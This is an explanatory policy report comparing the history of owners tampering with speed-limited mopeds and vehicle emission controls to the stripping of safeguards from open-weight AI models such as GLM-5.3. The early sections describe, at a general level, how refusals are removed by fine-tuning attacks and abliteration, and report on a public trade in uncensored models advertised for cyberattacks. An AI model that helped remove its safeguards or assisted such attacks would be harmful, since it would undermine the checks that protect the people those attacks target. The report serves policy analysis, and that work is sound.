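# What the history of owner tampering with regulated products teaches about open-weight AI safeguards

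## What owner tampering is, and how a released AI model resembles a restricted product

Owner tampering is the modification of a product by its owner, or by someone the owner pays, that removes a limit the law required. Mopeds are a simple example. Dutch law recognises one class of moped that may do 25 km/h and another that may do 45, and manufacturers build the same vehicle for both. *Tail-pipe emissions and fuel consumption of standard and tampered mopeds* (Hensema, van Mensch and Vermeulen, 2013), a report for the Dutch research institute TNO, states that the two versions differ only in their speed limiters. A speed limiter is a restrictor, which is a part or setting that holds an engine below the performance it could otherwise reach. When the TNO engineers removed the restrictor from a four-stroke moped of the faster class, its top speed rose from 40 to 56 km/h.

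GLM-5.3 is a language model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in 2026 for anyone to download. Its safeguards, the properties of a model or systems around it that are meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks, were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells access to competing models. Users who download the model can also change the model itself. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a version of GLM-5.3 that someone had stripped of its refusals and advertised for cyberattacks. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, took that version down in early October, but other stripped versions were still on the site in November.

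Regulators have about fifty years of experience with owners tampering with mopeds, exhaust systems, engine software and router firmware. When a legislature requires makers to build limits that are hard to remove, how much less do owners remove them? And does any of the answer apply to a released AI model, which is a file that anyone can copy?

### What counts as tampering

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), usually called Euro 7, sets emission rules for cars and trucks. It defines tampering as inactivating or modifying the engine, the pollution controls, the battery, the odometer or the software behind them in a way that makes the vehicle no longer comply. Under this definition, an owner who changes the engine and still has a compliant vehicle has not tampered with it. *Regulation (EU) No 168/2013* (2013), which covers mopeds and motorcycles, likewise accepts a modified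 vehicle that meets the requirements of its original category or of the new one it has moved into.

Laws differ on whether tampering must be intentional. Article 3 of the earlier European rule for heavy vehicles counted any change that worsened emissions, "whether intended or not". In the United States, the Clean Air Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2009), forbids removing a control after sale only if the person does so knowingly, and it exempts repairs that leave the control working. But American regulators read "removing" broadly. One example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) is running an engine without the urea its emission control needs.

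Owner tampering is a separate problem from theft. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 44/2014* (2014), which supplies the technical detail for mopeds and motorcycles, covers anti-tampering measures and devices against unauthorised use in separate articles. The engineering problems also differ. An immobiliser protects the owner from a stranger who has only a few minutes, whereas an anti-tampering measure protects other people from changes made by an owner who has the keys, a garage and as much time as the job takes.

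Wear is also separate, and Euro 7 handles it under durability, the maker's duty to keep vehicles within the limits over a set lifetime. Euro 7 addresses cheating by the maker by banning the "manipulation device", a design element that makes a vehicle look compliant during a test when it is not compliant on the road. The older term "defeat device" covers hardware or software that switches off or bypasses a required emission control, whether the maker fitted it or an owner bought it later.

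### Four places where law can act

A legislature can protect a limit by imposing a design duty, which is a legal duty on the maker to build the product so that the limit is hard to remove. The moped regulation requires makers to fit features against tampering and to "endeavour", using best engineering practice, to make harmful modifications technically impossible. The Commission's definition of anti-tampering measures requires prevention "as far as possible". Neither text requires a moped that nobody can modify. Authorities examine the measures at type approval, the official certification of a design before the maker may sell it. Euro 7 adds a duty that continues after approval and assumes the maker can still reach the product. When a weakness that permits tampering comes to light, the maker must take all possible measures to remove it, by software update or otherwise.

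The aftermarket, meaning the trade in parts, software and services fitted after sale, is another target. The U.S. Code forbids anyone to make, sell or install a part whose principal effect is to defeat a required control, if that person knows or should know the purpose. One practical reason to target the aftermarket is that most owners are not mechanics. DutchNews' *Moped dealers should be charged over souped-up scooters* (2016) describes a spot check for the Dutch Labour party in which 74 of 96 registered dealers agreed without hesitation to make a moped exceed 25 km/h. The party was campaigning to make such work a crime, and the check was not a survey, but riders in that market could pay for the change without having the skill to make it themselves.

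The law can also apply directly to owners. Until 1990, the American ban on removing controls after sale applied to manufacturers, dealers, repair businesses and fleet operators. Congress then extended it to "any person", including individuals working on their own trucks. Euro 7's ban on tampering applies to a narrower group, "economic operators and independent operators", which are terms European vehicle law uses for the trade.

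Finally, inspectors check products in use. Euro 7 requires makers to fit devices that transmit data from the vehicle for purposes including periodic roadworthiness tests and roadside checks. It also requires national authorities to verify whether vehicles can be tampered with, which tests the maker's work rather than the owner's. All of these checks require the vehicle to be somewhere an official can examine it.

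### What weights are, and where refusal sits

A language model works by doing arithmetic on text that it has converted to numbers. Its weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. Most of what they encode comes from pretraining. The developer has the model predict each next word fragment in an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to make the right answers more likely. A model that gets good at predicting chemistry textbooks has learned a good deal of chemistry. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, from trillions of word fragments, and that developers find it hard to remove knowledge later.

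Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. They show the model such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters or another model rank higher, until refusal becomes the likely response. This further adjusts the same weights, so there is no separate refusal component that the developer could seal against tampering.

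So whoever has the weights can adjust them again. A fine-tuning attack is further training of a released model in order to remove its safeguards or add a harmful ability. Abliteration removes the tendency to refuse by editing the model's internal activity or weights, without further training. In both cases the knowledge from pretraining stays where it was, and this is what makes the moped a reasonable picture of the model: a capable engine with a restriction that came later and is much slighter than the thing it restricts. (Pretraining data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the original training data, is closer to fitting a smaller engine.)

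Many of a commercial chatbot's safeguards are outside the model's weights. When a company hosts a model, users' requests go to its servers, where separate programs can screen both requests and answers, and staff can log misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The downloaded weights include any changes made by refusal training. A developer can also publish its filters, but they only work if the user chooses to run them, and Casper and colleagues call disabling them trivial. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached much the same view two years earlier, in its 2024 *Public Safety* analysis. The analysis acknowledges that people also use prompts to get around hosted models' safeguards, but notes that hosts have countermeasures, such as moderating what users send, which do not work reliably once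 the weights are released.

A company that hosts a model can also reverse an update. OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then returned to an earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month and whose downloaded copies the company cannot recall.

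Released models have clear counterparts to three of the four places where law acts on vehicles. The developer is the maker, the user is the owner, and there is a busy aftermarket. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose producers had deliberately removed the safety behaviour. Other people had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed versions that run on ordinary computers, about 2.4 for each original. The two trades are largely separate, since only 24% of the producers also redistribute. Three accounts did 52% of the repackaging, and one of them has since disappeared from the site. The inspector has no clear counterpart, because a model running on someone's own machine never has to pass anything like a roadworthiness test. The nearest substitute is the hosting site, which can see what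 people upload but not what they do with it afterwards.

### What would count as success

Someone defending a design duty might argue that it reduces the share of products that are modified, makes modification harder or more expensive, or reduces harm. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The share of owners who tamper can be a poor guide to the harm they cause. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners had tampered with about 15% of the country's diesel pickups over a decade. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Updates Enforcement Policy for Tampering and Defeat Devices* reports the agency's estimate that the resulting emissions equaled those of 9 million additional untampered trucks. The particular harm also has to be specified before anyone can measure it, because tampering can improve one outcome and worsen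 another. Without its limiter, the TNO moped used 23% less fuel on the official test cycle, but its combined hydrocarbon and nitrogen oxide emissions rose by 21% on that cycle and tripled at top speed. Hensema and colleagues concluded that the effects of tampering were "not necessarily adverse", but they tested only two mopeds and measured only exhaust and fuel use. They did not study crashes, the more obvious worry about a faster moped.

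Engineers working on open-weight models tend to judge safeguards by how much effort it takes to remove them. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make harmful modification "sufficiently onerous". This is close to the "as far as possible" standard in the moped rules, but the effort deters fewer people when the product is a model. If a moped's lock takes an afternoon to defeat, every rider who wants it removed has to spend an afternoon or pay a dealer to do it. Even if a model's safeguard takes a month to defeat, only one person has to do the work, because everyone else can download the modified model.

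Stripping a model's safeguards can also become much easier for reasons outside the developer's control. A tool that automated the work came into use in November 2025, and 10a Labs found that producers published about 89 stripped models a month before then and about 338 a month after. The number of applications built on such models had begun to climb earlier, in mid-2025, around the time that a popular distribution service matured. The timing alone doesn't show that the service caused the rise. If it did, then use depends more on how easily people can get a stripped model than on how hard it was to strip, and a design duty affects only how hard stripping is.

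Very little of the data measures harm from released models. 10a Labs judged 25% of the 1,643 applications it found to be explicitly malicious in design, but that figure doesn't measure how many people they harmed. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by October 6, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is weak evidence of safety, because a month is short and attackers do not usually name their tools. Still, it is a fair objection to treating the ease of removing safeguards as harm in itself.

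Even a real fall in tampering may be misleading if it comes from displacement, in which users switch from a product that has become hard to modify to another that serves the same purpose.

### Why the comparison is contested

Some people who favour open release like the comparison with vehicles. Dries Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay by the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, rejects drug approval as a template for AI regulation because regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has no set list of uses. Buytaert prefers the comparison with cars. Makers certify their vehicles to government standards, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a drunk customer who then causes harm. Each rule applies to whoever controls the decision. Buytaert would let developers publish weights by default and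 put separate duties on developers, distributors, product builders and users.

Buytaert also concedes the main objection, which is that release is effectively irreversible. Removing a moped's restrictor produces one fast moped, whose rider the police can stop on a public road, and the work has to be repeated for every other moped. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy, so one successful modification can supply everyone. The developer can neither recall the file nor repair it in place, so it could not carry out a duty like Euro 7's to fix weaknesses after sale. The hardest question in the comparison is how much of the vehicle record still applies given this difference, and the product histories have to come first.

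A moped's limit comes from statute, while refusal training has largely been the developer's own choice, and Zhipu evidently chose to do little of it. Removing a model's safeguards therefore works like owner tampering, but it meets the definition only where a law required them.

People also disagree about whether removing safeguards is wrong. Although Fasano and colleagues are alarmed by GLM-5.3, they say its abilities can help defenders secure their systems. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, calls them censorship and told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts in the same article that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but he objects to ready-made stripped models being available to everyone else.

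## Mopeds: speed limits built in by law and removed by riders

European law limits mopeds to an engine of 50 cubic centimetres and a top speed of 45 km/h, and some countries have slower classes limited to 25 or 30 km/h. An engine that size can push a light two-wheeler much faster, so makers have to restrict it. How easily a rider can remove the restriction depends largely on where in the machine it is.

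### How makers hold a moped to its speed

A petrol engine's power depends on how much air and fuel it burns in each cycle and how many cycles it completes per minute. A common restrictor is a narrow section in the intake pipe, which lets less air through. A throttle stop also limits air, by keeping the throttle valve from opening fully. Many scooters have a continuously variable transmission, in which a belt runs between pairs of discs and the gap between the discs sets the gear ratio. A spacer ring can limit how far the discs close, which keeps the scooter from reaching its highest ratio. The ignition system or the engine control unit (ECU), the computer that controls fuel, ignition and other engine settings, can also weaken or cut the spark above a chosen speed.

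Makers have a commercial reason to restrict a capable engine instead of designing a weaker one. Dittmar, Melz and colleagues (2003) explain in *Anti Tampering Devices relating to Two or Three Wheeled Motor Vehicles* that rules on licences, insurance and approval differ between countries, so makers tune one design down for the stricter markets, much as they do for the two Dutch classes. The European Commission had hired their employer, the German testing company TÜV Nord, to evaluate its anti-tampering rules. They point out that a buyer who knows the maker sells a faster version elsewhere, with the same brakes and frame, will see no danger in removing the restrictor. Removing it can also be very easy. On one motorcycle they examined, the throttle stop was a screw that anyone could take out without special tools.

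Some of the motives for tampering come from the law. Licence classes, road tax and insurance premiums often depend on engine size, power or speed, so a rider who makes a small machine perform like a bigger one saves money and may avoid an exam. Other riders want to keep up with traffic, enjoy tinkering, or don't want to be the slowest in a group of friends. A design duty doesn't remove any of these motives and can only make tampering harder or less rewarding.

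### The design duty of 1997

Chapter 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 97/24/EC* (1997) set anti-tampering rules for mopeds and motorcycles, which member states had to apply to new vehicles from June 1999. Riders could get faster parts from a maker's faster models, so the directive required that exchanging the cylinder, carburettor, intake pipe or exhaust between two of a maker's models raise a moped's top speed by no more than 5 km/h. The maker also had to declare that changes to the ignition and fuel feed would not raise top speed by more than 5 km/h. Removing the air filter was allowed to raise it by no more than 10%.

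The directive also targeted restrictors that are easy to remove. It banned artificial restrictions in the exhaust and any component, such as a throttle stop, that keeps the engine from reaching full load. Electronic limiters remained legal on mopeds, but the maker had to give the test authorities data and evidence that modifying or disconnecting the limiter would raise the top speed by no more than 10%, or to 49.5 km/h for a 45 km/h moped. A limiter that meets this test lowers the top speed only slightly, so the moped must already be slow without it. This rule seems to be the best idea in the chapter because it reduces what the rider gains by tampering, whereas a stronger bolt only makes tampering take longer.

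However, the drafting weakened these bans and the evidence rule. They belong to a part of the chapter that was mandatory only where a requirement "proves necessary to impede tampering" that would add more than 5 km/h. That left room to argue about which requirements a given moped needed. The moped that TNO tested gained far more than 5 km/h without its restrictor, so any measures its maker had taken did not keep the gain within that limit.

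The strictest rule in the chapter, imposed by the European Parliament and Council, covered light motorcycles of up to 125 cubic centimetres and 11 kilowatts rather than mopeds. Their intake had to contain a restricted section, and any attempt to alter that section had to destroy the part or leave the engine malfunctioning until someone restored it to its approved condition. Some AI researchers have tried to give models a similar property. Makers could comply in several ways, such as fitting an unremovable sleeve about as hard as a knife blade, or an intake pipe fixed with shear bolts, whose heads snap off during tightening and leave nothing for a spanner to grip. The pipe's wall had to be less than 4 mm thick at the narrow point, presumably so that anyone who tried to bore it out would break through.

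Marked parts, by contrast, help an inspector detect tampering. Under the directive, about a dozen components, from the air filter to the rear sprocket, carry an indelible code, and a plate fixed to the vehicle lists the correct codes. A rider can still swap the cylinder, and the markings help only if an officer stops the moped and compares the cylinder's code with the plate.

### The rules since 2016

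The European Commission tightened most of these rules in Annex II of its delegated regulation, which has applied since January 2016. The rule that interference must destroy the intake or disable the engine now covers mopeds. The regulation also sets specific limits for the transmission, which the old directive had covered only through markings and a few general provisions. The transmission cover must have at least two shear bolts or a fastening that only special tools can open. Any mechanism that limits the drive ratio must be part of the discs, so that nobody can gain more than 10% in speed without destroying them. If the maker uses spacer rings instead, removing all of them must not increase speed by more than 10%.

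The old 10% allowance for electronic limiters has gone. Makers must now show that modifying or disconnecting the limiter or its wiring "will not increase performance", although mopeds keep a general tolerance of 5% on their top speed. Makers must also protect the ECU's software against reprogramming and commit to not marketing interchangeable parts that could raise performance.

The European Commission was much less strict about medium-powered motorcycles, which are limited to 35 kilowatts. A maker may derive one from a machine of up to 70 kilowatts and need only declare that modifications will not more than double the approved power. The law therefore allows these riders a strong engine with a removable restriction, an arrangement it is meant to eliminate for mopeds. The rules are probably looser because many of these riders will soon qualify for the full licence and can then have the same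 machine legally converted.

### An evaluation without a baseline

Article 2 of the 1997 directive required the Commission to find out whether the anti-tampering measures were appropriate, inadequate or too extreme. TÜV Nord did the work between December 2002 and December 2003. Dittmar and colleagues sent questionnaires to vehicle makers, dealers in tuning parts, approval authorities and testing laboratories. They also telephoned inspectors and police forces, and searched catalogues and websites for tuning parts.

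Few of those contacted replied. About 26% of the makers took part, but they included all the important ones and accounted for about 90% of the European market. Of 88 parts makers and dealers, 18 responded, and only eight filled in the form correctly. Dittmar and colleagues suspected that the parts trade feared stricter legislation. Of 33 contacts at approval authorities, four replied, two with relevant information. Of 108 testing laboratories, 22 replied, four with useful information.

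On the main question, Dittmar and colleagues detected no trend in either direction since the directive came into force. Their data could hardly have distinguished a large effect from none, so this result does not show that the directive failed. Nobody had collected statistics before 1999, relatively few vehicles approved under the directive were on the road yet, and the checks the team knew of had never recorded whether a faulty vehicle was one of those approved. To measure the effect, the team proposed spot checks across the EU from 2004 to 2009, under identical conditions, on vehicles first registered before and after June 1999. The later figures from Austria, Denmark and Norway do not include that comparison.

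The estimate of the parts market is weaker still. The eight dealers with usable answers put parts that were not road legal at about 10% of their sales, and a third of those questioned denied selling any. Dittmar and colleagues then looked at what dealers advertised, found illegal parts in the brochures of firms that had denied selling them, and raised the estimate to 50% of turnover for mopeds and light motorcycles and 30% for larger machines. These percentages rest on catalogues and professional judgment, and a catalogue shows what is on offer, which may differ a good deal from what people buy. It is still awkward for the directive that the share was higher for the vehicles it protected than for those it left alone. (Riders of the most tightly limited machines also have the most to gain, which could explain the difference without any failure of the rules.)

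### The text, the aim and the parts trade

The makers reported that they had fitted only the measures that the directive explicitly described, and none to the larger motorcycles that it exempted. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that makers of vehicles and parts followed the text of the rules without trying to achieve the rules' aim. Approval authorities could do little about this, because a maker whose product satisfies the text has a legal right to approval.

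Replacement silencers are the clearest example. The noise rules did not require designs that prevented tampering, so firms obtained approval for silencers that an owner could make illegally loud by turning an adjustment screw. Some firms advertised how easy this was. The altered silencer still had its approval number on the outside, and even an expert had trouble seeing the change.

A ban on one kind of restrictor can lead makers to switch to another. Dealers had long converted mopeds between the 25 and 45 km/h classes with kits that relied on throttle stops and other mechanical restrictions, which the directive no longer allowed. One firm replaced its kits with an electronic device that could change a moped's top speed, ignition settings and maximum engine speed, and customers could program it with a Nintendo Game Boy.

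The makers reported that some older forms of tampering, such as changing carburettor jets, removing the air filter or replacing the camshaft, generally no longer improved an engine's performance, because electronic ignition now controlled so much of its behaviour. Dittmar and colleagues attributed this to the development of engines, so little of the change can be credited to the design duty. They also judged that the directive offered too little protection against electronic tampering, which the tuning trade was adopting at the same time.

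When asked who was responsible for tampering, the vehicle makers blamed the firms that made and sold tuning parts. They considered the existing design rules sufficient and suggested more roadside checks and stricter regulation of the aftermarket, up to a ban on tuning kits. The makers had a financial interest in this answer, because they would have had to pay for any stricter design rules, but the evidence partly supported them. Dittmar and colleagues found that the EU's rules addressed vehicle makers, while parts dealers were free to sell tampering components and offered the overwhelming majority of them. Labels reading "for racing use only" did not keep those parts off public roads.

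Member states could ban the kits, but this raised a question about trade, since a kit that is illegal in one country may be legal in the next. The EU's Court of Justice addressed that question in *Lahousse* (2010), a Belgian criminal case about equipment for raising the power or speed of mopeds. The court held that the type-approval directives did not stop a member state from regulating parts outside their scope, but that national rules still had to respect the free movement of goods. A national ban is therefore possible in principle, but its practical reach may be limited, because dealers were already selling across Europe through catalogues and the internet when TÜV Nord examined the market.

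A ban on kits also doesn't stop dealers from doing the work themselves, and most dealers in the Dutch Labour party's spot check were willing to. *Temaanalyse av mopedulykker 2007-2016* (Høye, 2017) cites a 2011 press report that it had become much more common for dealers in Norway to modify mopeds, often because parents wanted their children to keep up with traffic. *TUNE-IT?*, an undated research summary from Austria's transport ministry (BMK), reports that most parents there knew about the modification, and about three-quarters knowingly accepted that their children were breaking the law.

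### How many mopeds have riders modified?

Estimates from the 1980s, before the directive, put the share of speed-limited mopeds that had been tampered with anywhere from 2% to 95%, with police checks averaging about half. Dittmar and colleagues thought in 2003 that half might still be right. Later, in *Factors contributing to young moped rider accidents in Denmark*, Møller and Haustein (2016) examined police files on 2007 crashes involving riders aged 16 or 17 on light mopeds, which Danish law limits to 30 km/h. Høye studied the 27 fatal moped crashes in Norway between 2007 and 2016 and also collected earlier estimates for ordinary Norwegian traffic, so the figures do not all measure the same thing.

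| Place and date | Mopeds counted | Share modified | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht and Rotterdam, about 2003 | Vehicles in police spot checks | About 30% | Dittmar and colleagues |
| Amsterdam, about 2003 | None; a local estimate | 70–75% | Dittmar and colleagues |
| Norway, 1992 | Self-reports from 922 school students | 36% | Høye |
| Norway, 2008 | Self-reports from riders aged 16–19 | 50% | Høye |
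| Bergen, 2011 | Mopeds in a police check | 25% | Høye |
| Austria, undated | Mopeds in police checks, number not given | About 50% | BMK |
| Denmark, 2007 | 128 mopeds in police-reported crashes | 40% | Møller and Haustein |
| Norway, 2007–2016 | Mopeds in 27 fatal crashes | 59% | Høye |

Police checks probably overstate the share of mopeds that are modified, because officers tend to stop mopeds that look or sound suspicious. Dittmar and colleagues warn of this in the checks they collected, and the Austrian summary does not explain how the police chose which mopeds to test. There is less doubt about how extensive the modifications were. In Austria many of the modified mopeds could do 80 to 100 km/h, and some of the Dutch ones, with an approved power of only 0.9 kilowatts, could exceed 100 km/h.

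Crash samples have a different bias, since fast mopeds and reckless riders may both be overrepresented in them. In the Danish sample, 51 of the 128 mopeds were modified. Møller and Haustein judged that the modification had contributed to 37 of the crashes, and only one of those 37 riders was female. They took 14 crashes from each police district regardless of its size, and they cite an estimate that 74% of such crashes never reach the official statistics. The Norwegian investigators had no information about modification for a third of the fatal crashes, and Høye assumed that most of those mopeds were standard.

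Høye also uses the fatal crashes to estimate the danger. If 59% of the mopeds in fatal crashes are modified but only 25% of those in traffic are, the odds that a moped is modified are about 4.3 times as high in the fatal crashes. Høye therefore states that tampering more than quadruples the risk. This result depends heavily on the 25% figure from the Bergen police check. With the 50% that young riders themselves reported in 2008, the same calculation gives about 1.4, and a Dutch study that Høye cites found no difference between mopeds in crashes and mopeds in traffic. At least ten of the modified Norwegian mopeds had been going faster than 45 km/h, but Høye found only one crash, during a race, in which the speed had probably been a direct cause. In the summary, Høye writes that tampering probably increases the risk. A later passage offers what seems a safer reading, that the effect on the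 number of crashes is uncertain but tampering can make injuries worse.

Many riders believe instead that a faster moped is safer because it can keep up with the cars. Schoon, a Dutch researcher whom Høye cites, offered some theoretical support for this in 2004, arguing that a 30 km/h limit increased the risk at junctions, where drivers turning right overlooked slow mopeds at the edge of the lane. But a moped's low speed contributed to only one of the 27 Norwegian crashes, and the investigators thought that road should have been closed to mopeds anyway.

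In Høye's figures, the share of mopeds in fatal crashes that had been modified fell from 76% in 2007–2011 to 40% in 2012–2016, but the two periods contain only 17 and 10 crashes. Other dangerous habits fell even more steeply. The share of riders without a valid licence dropped from 53% to 10%, and the share known or suspected to be drunk or drugged dropped from 53% to zero. Anti-tampering design doesn't stop people from riding drunk or drugged, so a general change in who was riding, and how, is at least as likely as the design duty to explain the fall in modification. The stricter European rules can't have contributed much, because they applied only from January 2016.

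The 1997 directive did not make tampering rare. Well after makers had to comply, estimates of the share of mopeds in ordinary traffic that had been tampered with still ranged from about a quarter to a half. The directive may have prevented some tampering, but nobody knows what the rate would have been without it.

### Checks, and how owners prepare for them

When riders can remove a speed limiter, enforcing the limit depends on someone noticing the removal. Police stations told Dittmar and colleagues that officers discovered tampering on the road only when it obviously affected speed or noise, or when the rider had broken some other rule. One station replied that searching for modified vehicles was of no interest as long as nobody else was in direct danger. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that riders in most member states faced hardly any risk of a fine.

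Periodic inspection is more systematic, but owners know the date in advance. Germany's two-yearly motorcycle inspections found faults of kinds that tampering can cause in about 5% of machines, but roughly half of those were due to wear or technical defects. In random roadside checks in Britain, about 22% of exhaust systems failed, far more than in periodic inspections. Dittmar and colleagues took this gap as proof that owners refit the legal parts before an inspection and remove them afterwards.

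"Proof" is too strong, because an owner who replaces a rusty exhaust just before a test produces the same gap. Still, refitting is easy for anyone who has kept the original part, and electronics make it easier. One ignition device on sale for scooters in 2003 could already run in a normal or a tuned mode, so the owner had no part to refit. TÜV Nord also had an interest in the subject because it carries out vehicle inspections, although its engineers argued that inspections would work only if combined with unannounced roadside checks.

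During roadside checks, Swedish police commonly chased riders they suspected of having modified mopeds, which put everyone involved at considerable risk. As an alternative, officers tried visiting schools and other places where young people gather, to identify modified mopeds and talk to their riders. According to a Swedish study that Høye cites, the trial produced no observable change in behaviour or attitudes.

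Dutch police use roller test benches, on which an officer can run a moped up to its top speed in place. The bench measures the result of tampering, so the officer doesn't have to find the altered part or know what was done to it. A rider could still defeat the test with a hidden switch that restores the legal setting. The police now also use the benches on electric bicycles, which legally count as bicycles only if the motor stops assisting the rider at 25 km/h. Owners remove that limit for much the same reasons as moped riders, but the change is mostly electronic because there is no throttle stop or intake pipe to replace.

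Dittmar and colleagues wanted the EU's inspection rules to cover motorcycles, but their proposed amendment left out two- and three-wheeled mopeds. They worried that the inspection fee would add too much to the cost of running a small machine, though they acknowledged that small machines and their young riders had the greater potential for tampering. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed revised roadworthiness rules that also left small machines out of periodic inspection.

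## Emission controls in the United States: catalysts, leaded petrol and diesel deletes

The European Commission had no figures on modified mopeds from before its rules took effect, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected cars for missing emission controls through most of the 1980s. In 2020 it used sellers' records to estimate how many diesel pickups no longer had their controls. Tampering with petrol cars faded when the technology changed, but diesel owners were still removing controls when the federal government began to give up prosecuting the people who helped them.

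### Leaded petrol in cars built for unleaded

Most new American cars from the 1975 model year onward had a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust with a coated surface that turns carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into less harmful gases. Lead covers the coating and ruins it, so these cars needed unleaded petrol. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for older cars, usually for a few cents less per gallon. A driver who put it in a newer car saved money and noticed no harm, because a car runs well with a ruined catalyst.

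The EPA first tried to keep leaded petrol out of catalyst cars by regulating the size of nozzles and filler necks. Nozzles on leaded pumps had to be at least 0.93 inches across and those on unleaded pumps no more than 0.84, and carmakers had to fit catalyst cars with a filler neck too narrow for the larger nozzle. This inexpensive requirement worked well against mistakes but much less well against drivers who meant to use leaded petrol, since they could widen the neck or use a funnel. A few tankfuls could permanently damage the catalyst, even if the driver then went back to unleaded. Other owners replaced the catalyst with a plain pipe, often because they believed it reduced engine power.

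Carburettors, which mix fuel with air, had a similar weakness. A mechanic could turn a screw to make the idle mixture richer, which smoothed a rough engine but raised its carbon monoxide emissions. Makers first fitted plastic caps that limited how far the screw could turn, but mechanics pulled them off. From the 1981 model year, the EPA could test a new design at any idle mixture that someone could physically set. A maker that left the screw exposed therefore risked failing certification at a setting it never intended, so makers began sealing the screw behind metal plugs. The rule allowed the EPA to judge a design by its emissions after tampering, much as European regulators limit how much speed a moped may gain without its limiter.

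### What the EPA's surveys found

The EPA ran tampering surveys in most years from 1978 to about 1990. Its inspectors examined a few thousand cars a year, some at inspection stations and some at the roadside, where local police helped stop traffic. They checked whether each control was present and connected. To detect leaded petrol, they examined the filler neck, sampled the fuel in the tank and wiped the tailpipe with paper that changes colour on contact with lead.

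In a typical year, someone had removed or disabled an emission control on roughly one car in five, and about one car in ten showed signs of leaded petrol. The overall rate varied with the choice of inspection sites and did not decline steadily up to the middle of the decade. Older cars had much higher rates than new ones. Drivers could usually refuse roadside inspections, and those who had removed a catalyst had more reason to do so, so the true rates were probably somewhat higher.

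Tampering was less common in areas with inspection programmes, especially where inspectors looked for missing parts as well as measuring emissions. This comparison is better than anything available for mopeds, because the EPA applied the same checks in areas with and without inspection. However, areas that adopted inspection may have differed in other ways, such as the age of their cars, so the comparison doesn't prove that inspection reduced tampering. Inspection could still plausibly work better on catalysts than on motorcycle exhausts, because an owner who has ruined a catalyst with lead can't refit it to pass the inspection and has to buy another one.

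Both kinds of tampering ended because fuel and engines changed, not because manufacturers built better physical barriers. In 1985 and 1986 the EPA cut the permitted amount of lead in leaded petrol by about 90%, and sales dwindled as older cars left the road. A ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles followed in 1996. Over the same years makers replaced carburettors with electronic fuel injection, in which a computer reads an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and keeps correcting the mixture. This removed the screw mechanics had used to adjust the mixture, and most of the reason to adjust it. The surveys stopped in the early 1990s, so they don't show how quickly the remaining tampering declined, but drivers could no longer misuse leaded petrol once stations stopped selling it.

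### How the ban widened

The Clean Air Act of 1970 prohibited anyone from removing an emission control before a car's first sale. After the sale, the ban applied only to manufacturers and dealers, so federal law allowed an independent garage to remove a customer's catalyst. In 1977, Congress extended the ban to repair businesses and fleet operators, but not to individual owners or the shops that sold them replacement pipes. The 1990 amendments added both groups. During almost the whole period of the EPA's surveys, therefore, a driver who removed a catalyst at home broke no federal law, although many states had their own laws against it.

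A ban this broad could easily stop ordinary repairs. But since 1974, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026), the EPA has held that replacing an emissions part is not tampering if the person has a "reasonable basis" for knowing that emissions will not get worse. Such bases include restoring the vehicle's original configuration, passing an emissions test, and having California's approval for the part. To get that approval, the maker of a modified part must show, by testing or engineering analysis, that a vehicle will stay within California's standards.

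The EPA's 2020 policy makes an exception for onboard diagnostics, the system that monitors the emission controls and turns on the "check engine" light. Interfering with this system can lead to enforcement even if emissions stay the same. The exception is important for diesel trucks because removing their emission controls nearly always involves suppressing the system's warnings.

### What a diesel delete removes

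Many people first heard of defeat devices through Volkswagen, which pleaded guilty in 2017 to criminal charges over software it had installed to cheat official emissions tests. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and another $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. This was fraud by a manufacturer against regulators and customers, not tampering by owners. Volkswagen was also much easier to punish because it was a single wealthy company, whereas removing controls from pickups involves hundreds of thousands of owners and many small sellers.

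A modern diesel pickup has several emission controls. Exhaust gas recirculation feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine. This cools combustion, so the engine produces less of the nitrogen oxides that contribute to smog and lung disease. A particulate filter traps soot, and the engine occasionally burns extra fuel to clean it. Selective catalytic reduction removes most of the remaining nitrogen oxides. The truck sprays a urea solution, known as diesel exhaust fluid, into the exhaust, and ammonia from the urea reacts with the nitrogen oxides over a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. The driver has to keep the fluid tank filled.

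These controls work very well. The EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) puts a modern pickup's nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2 grams per mile, about a fiftieth of what was standard in the 1980s. Manufacturers more than doubled standard horsepower over the same period, so cutting emissions did not require less powerful engines.

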